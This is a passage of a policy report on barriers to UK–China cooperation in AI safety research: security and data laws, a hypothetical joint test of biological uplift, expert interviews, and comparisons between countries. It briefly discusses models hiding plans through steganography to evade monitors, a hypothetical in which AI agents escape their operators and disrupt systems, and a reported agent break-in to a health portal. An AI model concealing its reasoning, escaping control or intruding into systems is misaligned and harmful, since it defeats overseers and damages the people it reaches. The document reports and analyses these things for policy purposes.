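The *National Security Act 2023* is the most frightening British law for an individual scientist. Disclosing protected information for a foreign power carries up to life imprisonment, and stealing trade secrets for one carries up to 14 years. Section 3 also makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years, to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in activities that take place in Britain or harm British interests. Prosecutors need only prove that the scientist ought to have realised this from what they did know.

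That test became much easier to meet for one Chinese funder on 30 September 2026, when MI5, the domestic intelligence service, published an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 accused the institute of paying for academic research to improve the spying abilities of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics with British links had contributed to its projects, on subjects including AI and cybersecurity. The alert was the first of its kind that MI5 had independently issued in public, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told universities to "end all arrangements" with the institute.

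MI5 acknowledged only that some of these academics may not have known who was paying, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026). Some accounts, such as Mondaq's *MI5 Warning*, go further and describe all of them as unwitting. No one who works with CGTRI can plead ignorance now, and Kingsley Napley adds that university leaders can be personally liable if their neglect leads their institution to commit an offence.

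Universities responded by emailing staff to ask about past and present links with CGTRI, formal or informal, according to Infobae's *Las universidades británicas piden a sus académicos revelar vínculos con China* (2026). Universities may struggle to find every link. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that Britain has no national database of international research projects and that it is very hard to trace where a foreign partner's money ultimately comes from. A cautious university could turn down Chinese partners whose funding it can't trace, including harmless ones.

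A further law could widen the risk. According to the Home Office's *UK defences strengthened against foreign state-backed groups*, the home secretary has been able since July 2026 to designate organisations that carry out hostile acts for foreign states, and it is an offence to assist a designated organisation or take its money. While Parliament was debating the law, Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) warned that the bill's vague terms might discourage academic research.

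The 2023 Act also gives someone accused under section 3 a defence if they can show that they acted in accordance with an agreement to which the British government was a party. Scientists working under an official arrangement between AISI and CnAISDA could rely on it, but two universities with a private contract could not.

### Official guidance and the joint commission

The UK government's Research Collaboration Advice Team helps universities judge particular foreign partners. Its advice is not binding, and the team cannot make a university notify the government of a deal. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on security, publishes general guidance called Trusted Research.

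The science ministers of the UK and China met in Beijing in November 2025 as the UK-China Joint Commission. The UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025) lists climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture and food as fields for future joint research, but not AI. Even within these fields, the governments will not support subjects that either one excludes on security or legal grounds. They also agreed that partners should share results and that each project must comply with both countries' laws.

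These terms govern official support and create no legal rights or duties, so a university may still study AI safety with a Chinese partner. But it would probably have to find funding elsewhere and explain to its own security staff why it chose a field that ministers had left off the list. A study of AI in medicine might qualify as health research, but either government would probably exclude health research on whether AI can help someone make a pathogen.

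### Chinese laws on data and secrets

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, lets the authorities designate "important data", a class that also appears in the draft export catalogue. A laboratory must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before sending such data abroad. If it skips the assessment, the authorities can close its business, fine it up to 10 million yuan (roughly £1 million) and fine the people responsible up to 1 million yuan.

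The CAC relaxed its rules on sending data abroad in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation no longer need an assessment if they include no personal information or "important data". A laboratory may assume its data are not "important" unless the authorities have told it or publicly announced that they are. It can also send non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment. Laboratories should therefore be able to send most AI test scores abroad without involving the CAC.

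The Counter-Espionage Law is harder to plan for. A 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include other documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. The Ministry of State Security leads enforcement. Its officers can search electronic devices, stop suspects from leaving the country, and detain people for up to 15 days in cases too minor for a criminal trial. Courts can sentence serious offenders to life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. A British visitor who asks engineers in Shanghai how their unreleased model fails is asking a routine safety-testing question, but could have trouble proving that safety testing was the only purpose.

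China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers information, including scientific and technological information, that officials classify at one of three levels. Government bodies and public institutions classify their own information under the supervision of the national secrecy administration, and must check material for secrets before they publish it. The revision requires them to protect "work secrets", which are unclassified but could do harm if they leaked. An official who leaks a state secret can go to prison for up to seven years, and anyone who illegally gives one to a foreign organisation can be imprisoned for life.

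China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 worries foreign partners because Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Intelligence agencies decide when to ask for help, and anyone who obstructs them risks 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. Chinese officials defend the law by citing Article 8, which requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Even so, a Shanghai laboratory might not be able to keep a promise to withhold a British partner's data from the Chinese state.

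A general duty to cooperate with intelligence services does not make every Chinese partner an intelligence risk under British law. Section 3 requires that a scientist's conduct be *likely* to help an intelligence service, and the duty shows only that help is possible. If possibility were enough, the British government could not encourage joint work on crops and climate.

### A joint test for dangerous biological help

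Suppose a British university and a Shanghai laboratory want to test whether an AI model gives dangerous biological help. They recruit 200 volunteers with no laboratory training, half in each country. In each country, half the volunteers can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Each volunteer writes a plan for growing a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one, and specialists score the plans out of 100 without knowing who had the model. If the average score is 46 with the model and 34 without it, the model added 12 points. Running the test together is useful because a model may refuse a question in English but answer it in Chinese.

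The table lists the permissions they would need.

| Step | Permission | Who decides | Would identical AI rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | |
| A Shanghai microbiologist joins the British team for three months | ATAS certificate and visa | Foreign Office and Home Office | No |
| The university accepts the laboratory as a partner | Check on its funders and intelligence links | The university, with official advice if it wants it | No |
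| Both teams recruit volunteers | Ethics approval in each country | Ethics committees | No |
| **Data** | | | |
| The British team sends test questions and a scoring guide to Shanghai | Export licence, if they contain controlled information or it suspects a weapons purpose | Export Control Joint Unit | No |
| The British team sends volunteers' personal data | Safeguards required by data protection law | The university, supervised by the Information Commissioner's Office | No |
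| The Shanghai team sends its volunteers' answers to Britain | Usually the volunteers' consent; a security assessment if the answers are important data | The laboratory and the CAC | No |
| **Model access** | | | |
| Both teams download a published open-weight model | None | Nobody | Nothing to remove |
| The British team receives unpublished Chinese weights | Developer's consent and, under the draft catalogue, an export licence | Developer and Commerce Ministry | No |
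| Shanghai volunteers use a model with no CAC filing | Possibly confirmation that a closed trial is not a public service | CAC | Yes, if China adopted Britain's approach; no, if Britain adopted China's |
| The laboratory gains the right to use British test software | None in advance, but ministers may call in the deal | Cabinet Office | No |
| **Publication** | | | |
| The British authors send a draft to Shanghai or a foreign journal | Export licence, if it contains controlled information | Export Control Joint Unit | No |
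| The Shanghai authors publish | Secrecy review | The laboratory, under the secrecy administration's rules | No |

Identical AI rules would remove at most one of these permissions, and only if both countries adopted the British rules. The research exemption in the Interim Measures may already make that permission unnecessary.

The two British export licences may not be needed either, because instructions for growing a harmless virus are unlikely to be on a control list. But the scoring guide might compare the virus with a listed pathogen, and under the UK government's *Export controls* even unlisted material needs a licence if the sender suspects that it might be used in biological weapons. Technical assistance with such weapons also needs a licence, according to the UK government's *Export of technology*, so using a video call would not avoid the requirement. A Chinese address alone is not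 grounds for suspicion, but the university has to investigate its partner before it can say that it has no grounds.

The partners could avoid needing several permissions by writing separate questions, testing their own volunteers and exchanging only average scores. The microbiologist could stay in Shanghai, and no dangerous material or personal data would cross a border. But they would lose some of the benefit of working together. If the model helped the Shanghai volunteers more, the reason might be the language or easier questions, and neither team could look at the other's questions to find out.

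Matching AI rules might still help indirectly. If both countries required developers to test whether their models could help people make biological weapons, officials would need approved test procedures and might grant general permission to exchange the results. But that permission would come from security officials, who could grant it now without matching rules.

### How far national security should reach

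In a joint address with the head of the FBI in July 2022, the head of MI5 had already warned people working on AI and advanced research that their know-how probably interested the Chinese Communist Party. The CGTRI alert is more persuasive than that general warning because it names a funder, a method and a number of academics, although MI5 has not published the evidence behind it.

Safety research can also pass on useful capabilities. The scoring guide in the example has to record which mistakes ruin a culture, so a reader can learn from it which mistakes to avoid. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do must learn how to get the most out of it, and what they learn can also improve the model at ordinary work. MI5's list of CGTRI topics includes steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other material, which safety researchers study to find out whether a model could hide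 its plans in innocent-looking text. A spy agency could use a good detector of such messages to check which of its own would go unnoticed. The danger varies greatly between areas of research, which is a reason to judge projects individually.

AI Safety in China reports that in May 2025 the Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, told a business forum that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security" and hindering scientific cooperation. In the same speech he called for international cooperation on AI and for risk testing. The embassy dismissed the MI5 alert as "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026).

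The Chinese government's own practice weakens Zheng's complaint. Its white paper on national security, published in the same month, also opposes overstretching the concept, yet it counts AI among more than 20 fields of security. China's Counter-Espionage Law is at least as vague as anything in the British Act. But Chinese overreach doesn't show that Britain has the balance right, and some British evidence supports Zheng. Luo never learned why he was considered a risk, and outsiders cannot check whether the refusals are proportionate because the figures are secret.

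Universities also have an incentive to be too cautious. *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* (2026), by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that universities receive ambiguous guidance and then bear the burden of following it. A vice-chancellor may be prosecuted for approving a bad partnership but faces no penalty for refusing a good one, even if the refusal leaves a dangerous model untested. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of changed guidance, abandoned investments and severed ties with one funder, and includes no named AI safety project that was harmed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a project that a university rejects at the first meeting leaves no public trace.

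Leaving shared dangers unstudied is also a security risk. If a Chinese open-weight model gives dangerous biological help only in Chinese, a British team without Chinese-speaking biologists may miss it, while an attacker anywhere can use a translator. At roundtables held by Chatham House and Aspen Digital in October 2024, participants in London suggested seeking "common cause" with China on AI safety. In Washington, some experts on nuclear disarmament feared that treating AI as a security contest would obstruct its governance, as military competition had obstructed nuclear safety.

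The evidence justifies checking who pays for research and keeping some test material at home, but not avoiding Chinese partners altogether. MI5 did not ask for that; it told universities to leave one funder and look carefully at the money behind other projects. Ministers could make this distinction easier to apply by adding AI safety to the joint commission's fields, with dangerous subjects excluded as they already are in health. They could also put the most sensitive permitted work under a government agreement so that the section 3 defence applies. China would have to give its scientists a similar assurance that sharing agreed test results is not espionage. Neither country would need to change its AI rules to take these steps.

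## Evidence from researchers and from other pairs of countries

British and Chinese laws show what could obstruct a joint AI safety project. Evidence of what actually obstructs such projects can come from experts who might take part, or from comparing how well countries cooperate when their AI rules are similar and when they differ.

### Interviews with 24 experts

The most direct study is *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks* (2024), for which Xu and Castro spoke with 24 experts, 19 from China and five from Britain, between March and June of that year. They chose the experts, who worked at universities, research institutes, technology companies and consultancies, for their knowledge of AI technology and policy rather than at random. They sought out more Chinese experts because Western media had already covered British views widely. Each expert spoke for about an hour,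 either in one recorded interview or in several short conversations documented in notes. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and counted them.

When asked what worried them most about AI safety, 17 of the 24 experts first mentioned unsafe systems, such as ones that give wrong answers, fail in unfamiliar conditions or injure a user. Four first mentioned harm to society, and three an irreversible global catastrophe. Among the wider harms, the British experts worried more about children and unemployment, while some of the Chinese experts raised existential threats and AI weapons. Only five of the experts were British, too few to represent the country, but these answers do not fit the idea that Chinese people see AI danger mainly as a threat to political order.

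All the experts thought open-source AI had significant benefits, and their main worry about it was malicious use. One expert from each country pointed out that a determined attacker could misuse either an open or a closed model.

Experts in both countries found their own government's approach to regulation reasonable. A British expert praised ministers for taking their time and relying on sector regulators. A Chinese expert welcomed the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, a proposal by Chinese legal scholars, for its tax deductions and financial support for open-source AI. But in their findings, Xu and Castro do not discuss the Interim Measures, which had been in force since the previous August. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the filing requirement had hindered anyone.

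Twenty of the 24 experts named geopolitical uncertainty as the main barrier to international collaboration, two named cultural differences, and two named the limited involvement of technical experts in international talks. Domestic regulation appears only in the explanation of cultural differences, along with values, communication styles and differently trained models. So at most two experts could have had AI rules in mind as the main barrier.

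That is good evidence that few of these experts saw regulation as the biggest problem, but weaker evidence that they saw it as no problem. The three figures add up to 24, so Xu and Castro seem to have counted each expert once. An expert who thought geopolitics was the worst obstacle and regulation a close second would then be counted only under geopolitics.

"Geopolitical uncertainty" is also a broad category. It covers mistrust between scholars and the rivalry between the United States and China, and one British expert's answer in this category mentions export controls. Export controls are regulations, so the study's most common answer includes some legal obstacles, though aligning British and Chinese AI rules would not remove them.

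The experts also disagreed about Britain's role. Several British experts thought a country outside the contest between America and China, such as their own, should lead. All the Chinese experts preferred the United Nations or another body that excludes nobody, and they tended to group Britain with the United States. Burnham was still presenting Britain as one of the "honest brokers" in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If the Chinese experts' view is common in Beijing, changing British AI law would do little to make Britain more attractive as a broker.

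### Weaknesses of the interviews

The percentages mean little beyond this small, hand-picked sample, especially for the British, who numbered only five. Xu and Castro write that most experts from both countries named geopolitics, which implies at least three of the five Britons and 15 to 17 of the 19 Chinese. If two of the Britons had answered differently, British opinion would have looked split. The question was also about international collaboration in general, and most of the quoted answers concern the United States and China.

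People in China may have hesitated to criticise their government's rules to an American think tank, even anonymously, and blaming great-power rivalry is safer. This could have lowered the number who mentioned regulation, but it doesn't explain why the British experts were equally content with their own country's approach.

The Center for Data Innovation, which published the study, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally argues for light regulation of technology. The center therefore has a reason to present open-source AI favourably, and Xu and Castro conclude that it offers a unique opportunity for joint work. The center has less reason to play down the harm regulation does, so their finding on barriers is harder to attribute to its politics than their recommendation is.

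When the interviews took place in 2024, CnAISDA did not exist and TC260 had not yet published its first safety framework. One British expert saw a "breathing period" for dialogue before that autumn's American election, which Donald Trump won. The greatest change since then came in October 2026, when the Chinese government proposed export licences for the largest open-weight models. The field that Xu and Castro recommended as most promising may therefore become one of the most regulated. If Xu and Castro repeated the interviews now, more experts would probably mention rules, and they would probably mean export and security rules.

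Researchers can check such opinions against behaviour by counting the papers that British and Chinese scientists write together. If the number of joint AI safety papers held steady after the Interim Measures took effect, the measures probably did little harm to joint research. A fall would be harder to interpret, because security checks on visas and research partners could also have caused it. Neither result would show much about the testing of unreleased models, which often produces no paper.

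### Five pairs of countries

If differences in AI rules were a major obstacle, we would expect countries with similar rules to cooperate more easily than countries with different ones. The table compares this explanation with the main alternative, which is whether the countries are aligned on security. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Pair | Similarity of AI rules | Alignment on security | Cooperation by late 2026 |
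|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | High. Both test frontier models through voluntary agreements. | High. Both belong to NATO and the Five Eyes. | Joint tests, but an interruption in September 2026. |
| Britain and Canada | Fairly high. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in 2025. | High. Both belong to NATO and the Five Eyes. | A partnership renewed in October 2026. |
| Britain and the European Union | Low. The EU has a general AI law. | Fairly high. Most EU members belong to NATO. | Joint tests through an international network. |
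| The United States and China | Low. China requires filings before launch. | Low. They are strategic rivals. | An official dialogue and an agreed channel for incidents. |
| Britain and China | Low. China requires filings before launch. | Low. Each treats the other as a security risk. | Shared declarations and some official contact. |

No pair combines similar AI rules with low alignment on security. Such a pair would be the most useful, because it would show whether governments that distrust each other cooperate more when their AI rules match.

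### Britain and the United States in 2026

Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the UK's AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". The American government works in much the same way. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither the UK nor the US had a general law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing.

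The two countries also shared access to unreleased models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order that month allowed developers to volunteer to give the American government a preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner" saw them. The threshold for which models qualify is classified.

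Ten days after the order, the government told Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A peer said in the same Lords debate that the company had less than 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not easily comply any other way. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of the new testing framework, so British officials could not be sure when their turn would come.

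Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters report published by CNA. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

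The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that, according to the American official, the White House wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models. The worry was plausible, since Australia had disclosed a day earlier that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal.

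The interruption was partial and short. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Anthropic never said publicly that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He credited several weeks of work with the American government and the developers, including a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports.

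Narayan named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's story. The Telegraph's report is therefore the better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to share their models again. The minister was cautious about how long the access would last. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

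Britain and the United States are close allies, and their rules on testing were about as similar as those of any two countries with frontier expertise. Yet a single request from a security office interrupted access. Similar rules therefore don't guarantee joint testing, or even that one country can test the other's models.

Britain could not have prevented the interruption by copying the American measure. By September the two countries' rules did differ, because the American government had a classified threshold and a first look at new models, and Britain had neither. The interruption could be blamed on this difference, since access came back when the Americans withdrew the measure. But a British rule that gave AISI the first look at British models would not have given it Mythos 5.1. The obstacle was what the American government wanted from American companies, just as a Chinese export licence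 would be an obstacle whatever British law required.

A better objection is that Britain was vulnerable because its system is voluntary, so Anthropic could agree to the White House's request without breaking any British law. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy, and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

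A statutory power would have given Anthropic a reason to resist the White House. But the committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. Anthropic could then have obeyed both British law and the White House by launching later in Britain. The power would have protected British users from an untested model without giving AISI earlier access to it. The same would be true of a Chinese developer whose government told it to keep a model in China.

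The British and American governments also have different aims, despite their similar rules. Burnham told business leaders in New York that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, while Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". America also spends less on testing, with its counterpart to AISI receiving about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The smaller budget gives American officials a practical reason to share models with AISI, whatever they think of global rules.

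### Canada, the European Union and the limits of trust

Of all its partners, Britain has the fewest difficulties with Canada. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so Canada, like Britain, has no general AI law. The two countries renewed their partnership in October 2026 and agreed to work on interoperable standards for AI security and to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes.

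Britain and Canada have similar AI rules and similar alliances, so their partnership cannot show which of these made it possible. Their work on standards is more informative because it shows that similar laws do not automatically lead to common ways of testing. No AI law in either country specifies how to run an evaluation, so they have to negotiate common methods.

The European Union is a better comparison with China because it also has binding AI rules that Britain lacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. AISI and the AI Office nevertheless both belong to the international network of institutes that has run joint tests, which suggests that differences in legal form are not enough to prevent technical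 cooperation.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries, such as the UK, provided that an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. It does not require the other country to have a similar AI law. The British government wants to allow information collected under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to be shared with partners throughout the European Economic Area.

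That bill offers the clearest comparison between the EU and China. Both have binding AI rules that differ from Britain's, but only the EU could receive the information, so differences in AI rules cannot explain why the two were treated differently. Trust is the most likely explanation, although similar data protection laws may also have helped, since Britain inherited most of its own from its time in the EU.

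Regulatory differences still cause some trouble between friendly governments. Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities", a term that fits Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's Office better than AISI, which is not a regulator. AISI, the British body that best understands frontier models, might therefore be the wrong one to receive the AI Office's files. The two sides could solve this by sending the files through a British regulator or by agreeing that AISI counts. Lawyers would need time to work that out, and the delay would be a hindrance by the counterfactual test, though a small one because both governments want to solve the problem.

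### The United States and China

America and China have less in common than any other pair in the table, except perhaps Britain and China. The Chinese government decides whether a public chatbot may launch, while the American government relies on voluntary tests. Each regards the other as its main rival in AI. Even so, they held an official dialogue on AI in September 2026.

The dialogue took place in the United States and was the first on AI under the US-China trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. At a summit in Washington the same month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare their best ways of testing advanced models before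 release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

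The officials' own meeting was planned separately. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November. A scheduled meeting is weaker evidence of cooperation than the September dialogue and the two summits.

None of this made the two governments trust each other. Three days before they discussed AI accidents in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent presented America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

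Rivals may have a stronger reason than friends to talk about accidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks what would happen if an American or Chinese AI agent got into the other country's sensitive infrastructure. Neither government would have an obvious way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack, whereas Canada would be unlikely to suspect Britain of ordering one. Each government can also do something about the models that worry the other, because the leading developers are American and Chinese.

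Britain cannot offer China as much as the United States can, because it has no frontier developer of its own whose conduct it could promise to restrain. A Chinese official with a complaint about an OpenAI agent would call the US government. This explanation for the weaker cooperation between Britain and China doesn't involve AI rules or mistrust, and the 2024 interviews would probably not have revealed it.

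The American and Chinese results are still modest. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, says the value of the incident channel depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Incidents could include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two countries have shown that governments with different rules and opposed interests can agree to talk and to create a channel, but they haven't shown that the channel works.

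### What five pairs can show

This comparison cannot isolate a cause, because it covers only five pairs and they differ in far more than AI rules and security. Some share a language or an intelligence alliance, and some include a country with frontier developers. Britain also appears in four of the five. The table could also fit other explanations for the difficulties between Britain and China, such as the distance between London and Beijing.

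Comparing other pairs of countries can, however, test claims that allow no exceptions. Similar AI rules are not sufficient for testers in one country to examine the other's unreleased models, because Britain and the United States had similar rules in September 2026 and AISI still lacked Mythos 5.1. Nor are similar rules necessary for an official dialogue on AI risk, since the United States and China held one without them, or for joint testing, which Britain and the EU carried out without them.

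These results apply to particular kinds of cooperation and may not extend to others. Rivals that can hold a dialogue may not be able to share unreleased models, and a network of friendly institutes that can run a joint test may not be able to agree on a treaty.

The comparison also weakens the simplest version of the security explanation. Alignment on security is not sufficient for cooperation, since Britain and the United States had an interruption despite being close allies. Nor is it necessary for every kind of cooperation, since the United States and China made progress on incidents even though they are rivals. It seems to matter most when one side would have to hand over something that could hurt it, such as an unreleased model or a report on a weak point in its defences. Two governments can warn each other about a runaway agent without handing over either.

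Even one pair of countries with matching rules and poor relations would not show whether regulatory differences hinder cooperation. Poor relations could explain why they failed to cooperate, or some shared fear could explain why they succeeded. But several such pairs with similar results would be much better evidence than anything available now.

### Cooperation beyond talk

People who think divergence matters can accept these counterexamples and still defend their view. Governments usually begin with the kinds of cooperation that their laws make easy, such as talking, signing declarations and testing models that anyone can download. Looking only at what they have done so far therefore makes legal differences look harmless. On this view, those differences start to cause trouble when a government has to act on its promises.

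The agenda for the American and Chinese talks supports this. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state media, says the two sides would need a common classification of AI risks, because they cannot coordinate if they mean different things by a "major risk". They would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The commentary quotes no treaty text, but it cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side.

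Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that subject would directly affect domestic AI rules. China already requires developers to pass an assessment before launch, while the American government would have to make a voluntary practice mandatory or persuade every company to follow it anyway.

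The same problem could affect Britain and China. Suppose the two governments promise to tell each other whenever an AI agent escapes its operator's control, and in one year 40 agents do so in each country. Ten of each 40 seriously disrupt someone else's systems, and their developers stop the other 30 before they do any damage.

Under China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, the authorities should learn of all ten serious cases. In Britain a case reaches a regulator if the victim runs an essential service, but the developer has no separate duty to report it. If only six of the ten victims run essential services, the British government learns of six cases. China then sends Britain ten reports and receives six, and Chinese officials may suspect that Britain is hiding the other four.

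In that example, divergence does hinder cooperation. If Britain made developers report serious incidents, it could send all ten, and one source of suspicion would disappear. The Commons committee includes the lack of mandatory incident reporting in its list of ten gaps. The American government dislikes binding rules, but Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

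But the difference between the two laws accounts for only four of the missing British reports. Neither country's rules reliably require developers to report the 30 harmless escapes, which may be the most useful cases because scientists could study how each agent got out before one does real damage. If Britain copied China's present rules, both governments would still miss these cases. To learn about them, both would have to add the same new reporting duty or persuade developers to volunteer the information.

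Cooperation between Britain and the EU suggests that countries can work together more deeply without fully matching their laws. Two governments whose systems differ in almost everything else can share files under a confidentiality agreement if both trust the people who will read them. To share the incident reports, Britain and China would need a common definition of an escape, a named office in each capital and permission to pass on what companies have disclosed. They could agree on the definition long before they agreed on whether chatbots should need a government filing. Permission would be harder, since the pending British bill would prevent reports made under it from going to Beijing.

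## Direct talks between the two governments and their institutes

British and Chinese officials have discussed AI with each other since at least September 2024. In their published accounts, they describe no joint safety project, name no office that either side could call about a runaway agent, and do not complain about each other's AI rules.

### From arms control to AI

Direct talks on AI between the two governments began as part of talks about weapons. Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at the Chinese foreign ministry, met Stephen Lillie, a British director for defence and international security, in London on 20 September 2024. The ministry's *China and the UK Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2024) lists AI among subjects that included nuclear non-proliferation, outer space and the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China.

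Sun also co-chaired a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2025 with Chris Jones, the Foreign Office's director for international science and technology. AI Safety in China calls it the first dialogue on AI between the two governments. Sun brought officials from China's economic planning agency, its science and industry ministries, and the CAC. Jones brought colleagues from the science and business departments, the Cabinet Office and the British embassy, according to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

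The two sides supported "continued exchanges, mutual learning, and practical cooperation". They agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, to help developing countries build AI capacity, and to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The ministry's account contains no date for another meeting, no project, and no reference to testing, incidents or loss of control.

It is unclear whether the British raised those subjects. The British government had not published its own account when the newsletter AI Safety in China covered the meeting soon afterwards. The newsletter suggested that frontier safety might have been on the agenda, because Britain often raises it, but could not confirm this. The prominence of developing countries may therefore reflect what China wanted to publicise more than how the officials spent their time.

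The list of participants included the CAC but no British regulator. AISI and CnAISDA were not on it either, although AISI was then part of the science department and its staff could have attended under that name. The officials also exchanged views on their "respective policies", so they discussed the difference between the two systems, and it did not stop them from meeting. China Daily (2025) reports that on the same day the British delegation visited the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation in Beijing, to discuss AI governance.

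### The dialogue reported in May 2026

A second AI dialogue may have taken place exactly a year later. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), a summary from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that Sun and Jones chaired a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026. Neither government appears to have published a statement confirming it.

MLex may have put the wrong year on the 2025 statement. Its summary gives the same day of the month, chairs, ministries and points of agreement as that statement. MLex calls Jones director of technology and analysis, which differs from the title in the Chinese ministry's English statement, but the state broadcaster's reporter Sun Ye (2025) had already used MLex's version for the first meeting, in *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*. MLex posted its summary soon after midday in Beijing on the day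 of the supposed meeting, which left the officials little time to finish meeting and publish a statement.

The weekday is evidence for a second dialogue, since 20 May 2026 was indeed a Wednesday, whereas the 2025 meeting was on a Tuesday. Governments also sometimes repeat an annual meeting with the same people and much the same wording. But until either government confirms the second dialogue, it is safer to count only the first. Even if the second took place, it added little, since the summary contains nothing more specific than support for stronger practical cooperation.

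### Security officials and foreign ministers in 2026

In January 2026 British and Chinese security officials set up a forum on hacking, the Cyber Dialogue, after a series of accusations soured relations. People familiar with the agreement said it would improve communication, let officials discuss deterrence in private and help prevent escalation, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). They spoke anonymously because the governments had not made the agreement public, so outsiders can't tell which agencies take part, how often they meet, or whether they discuss AI.

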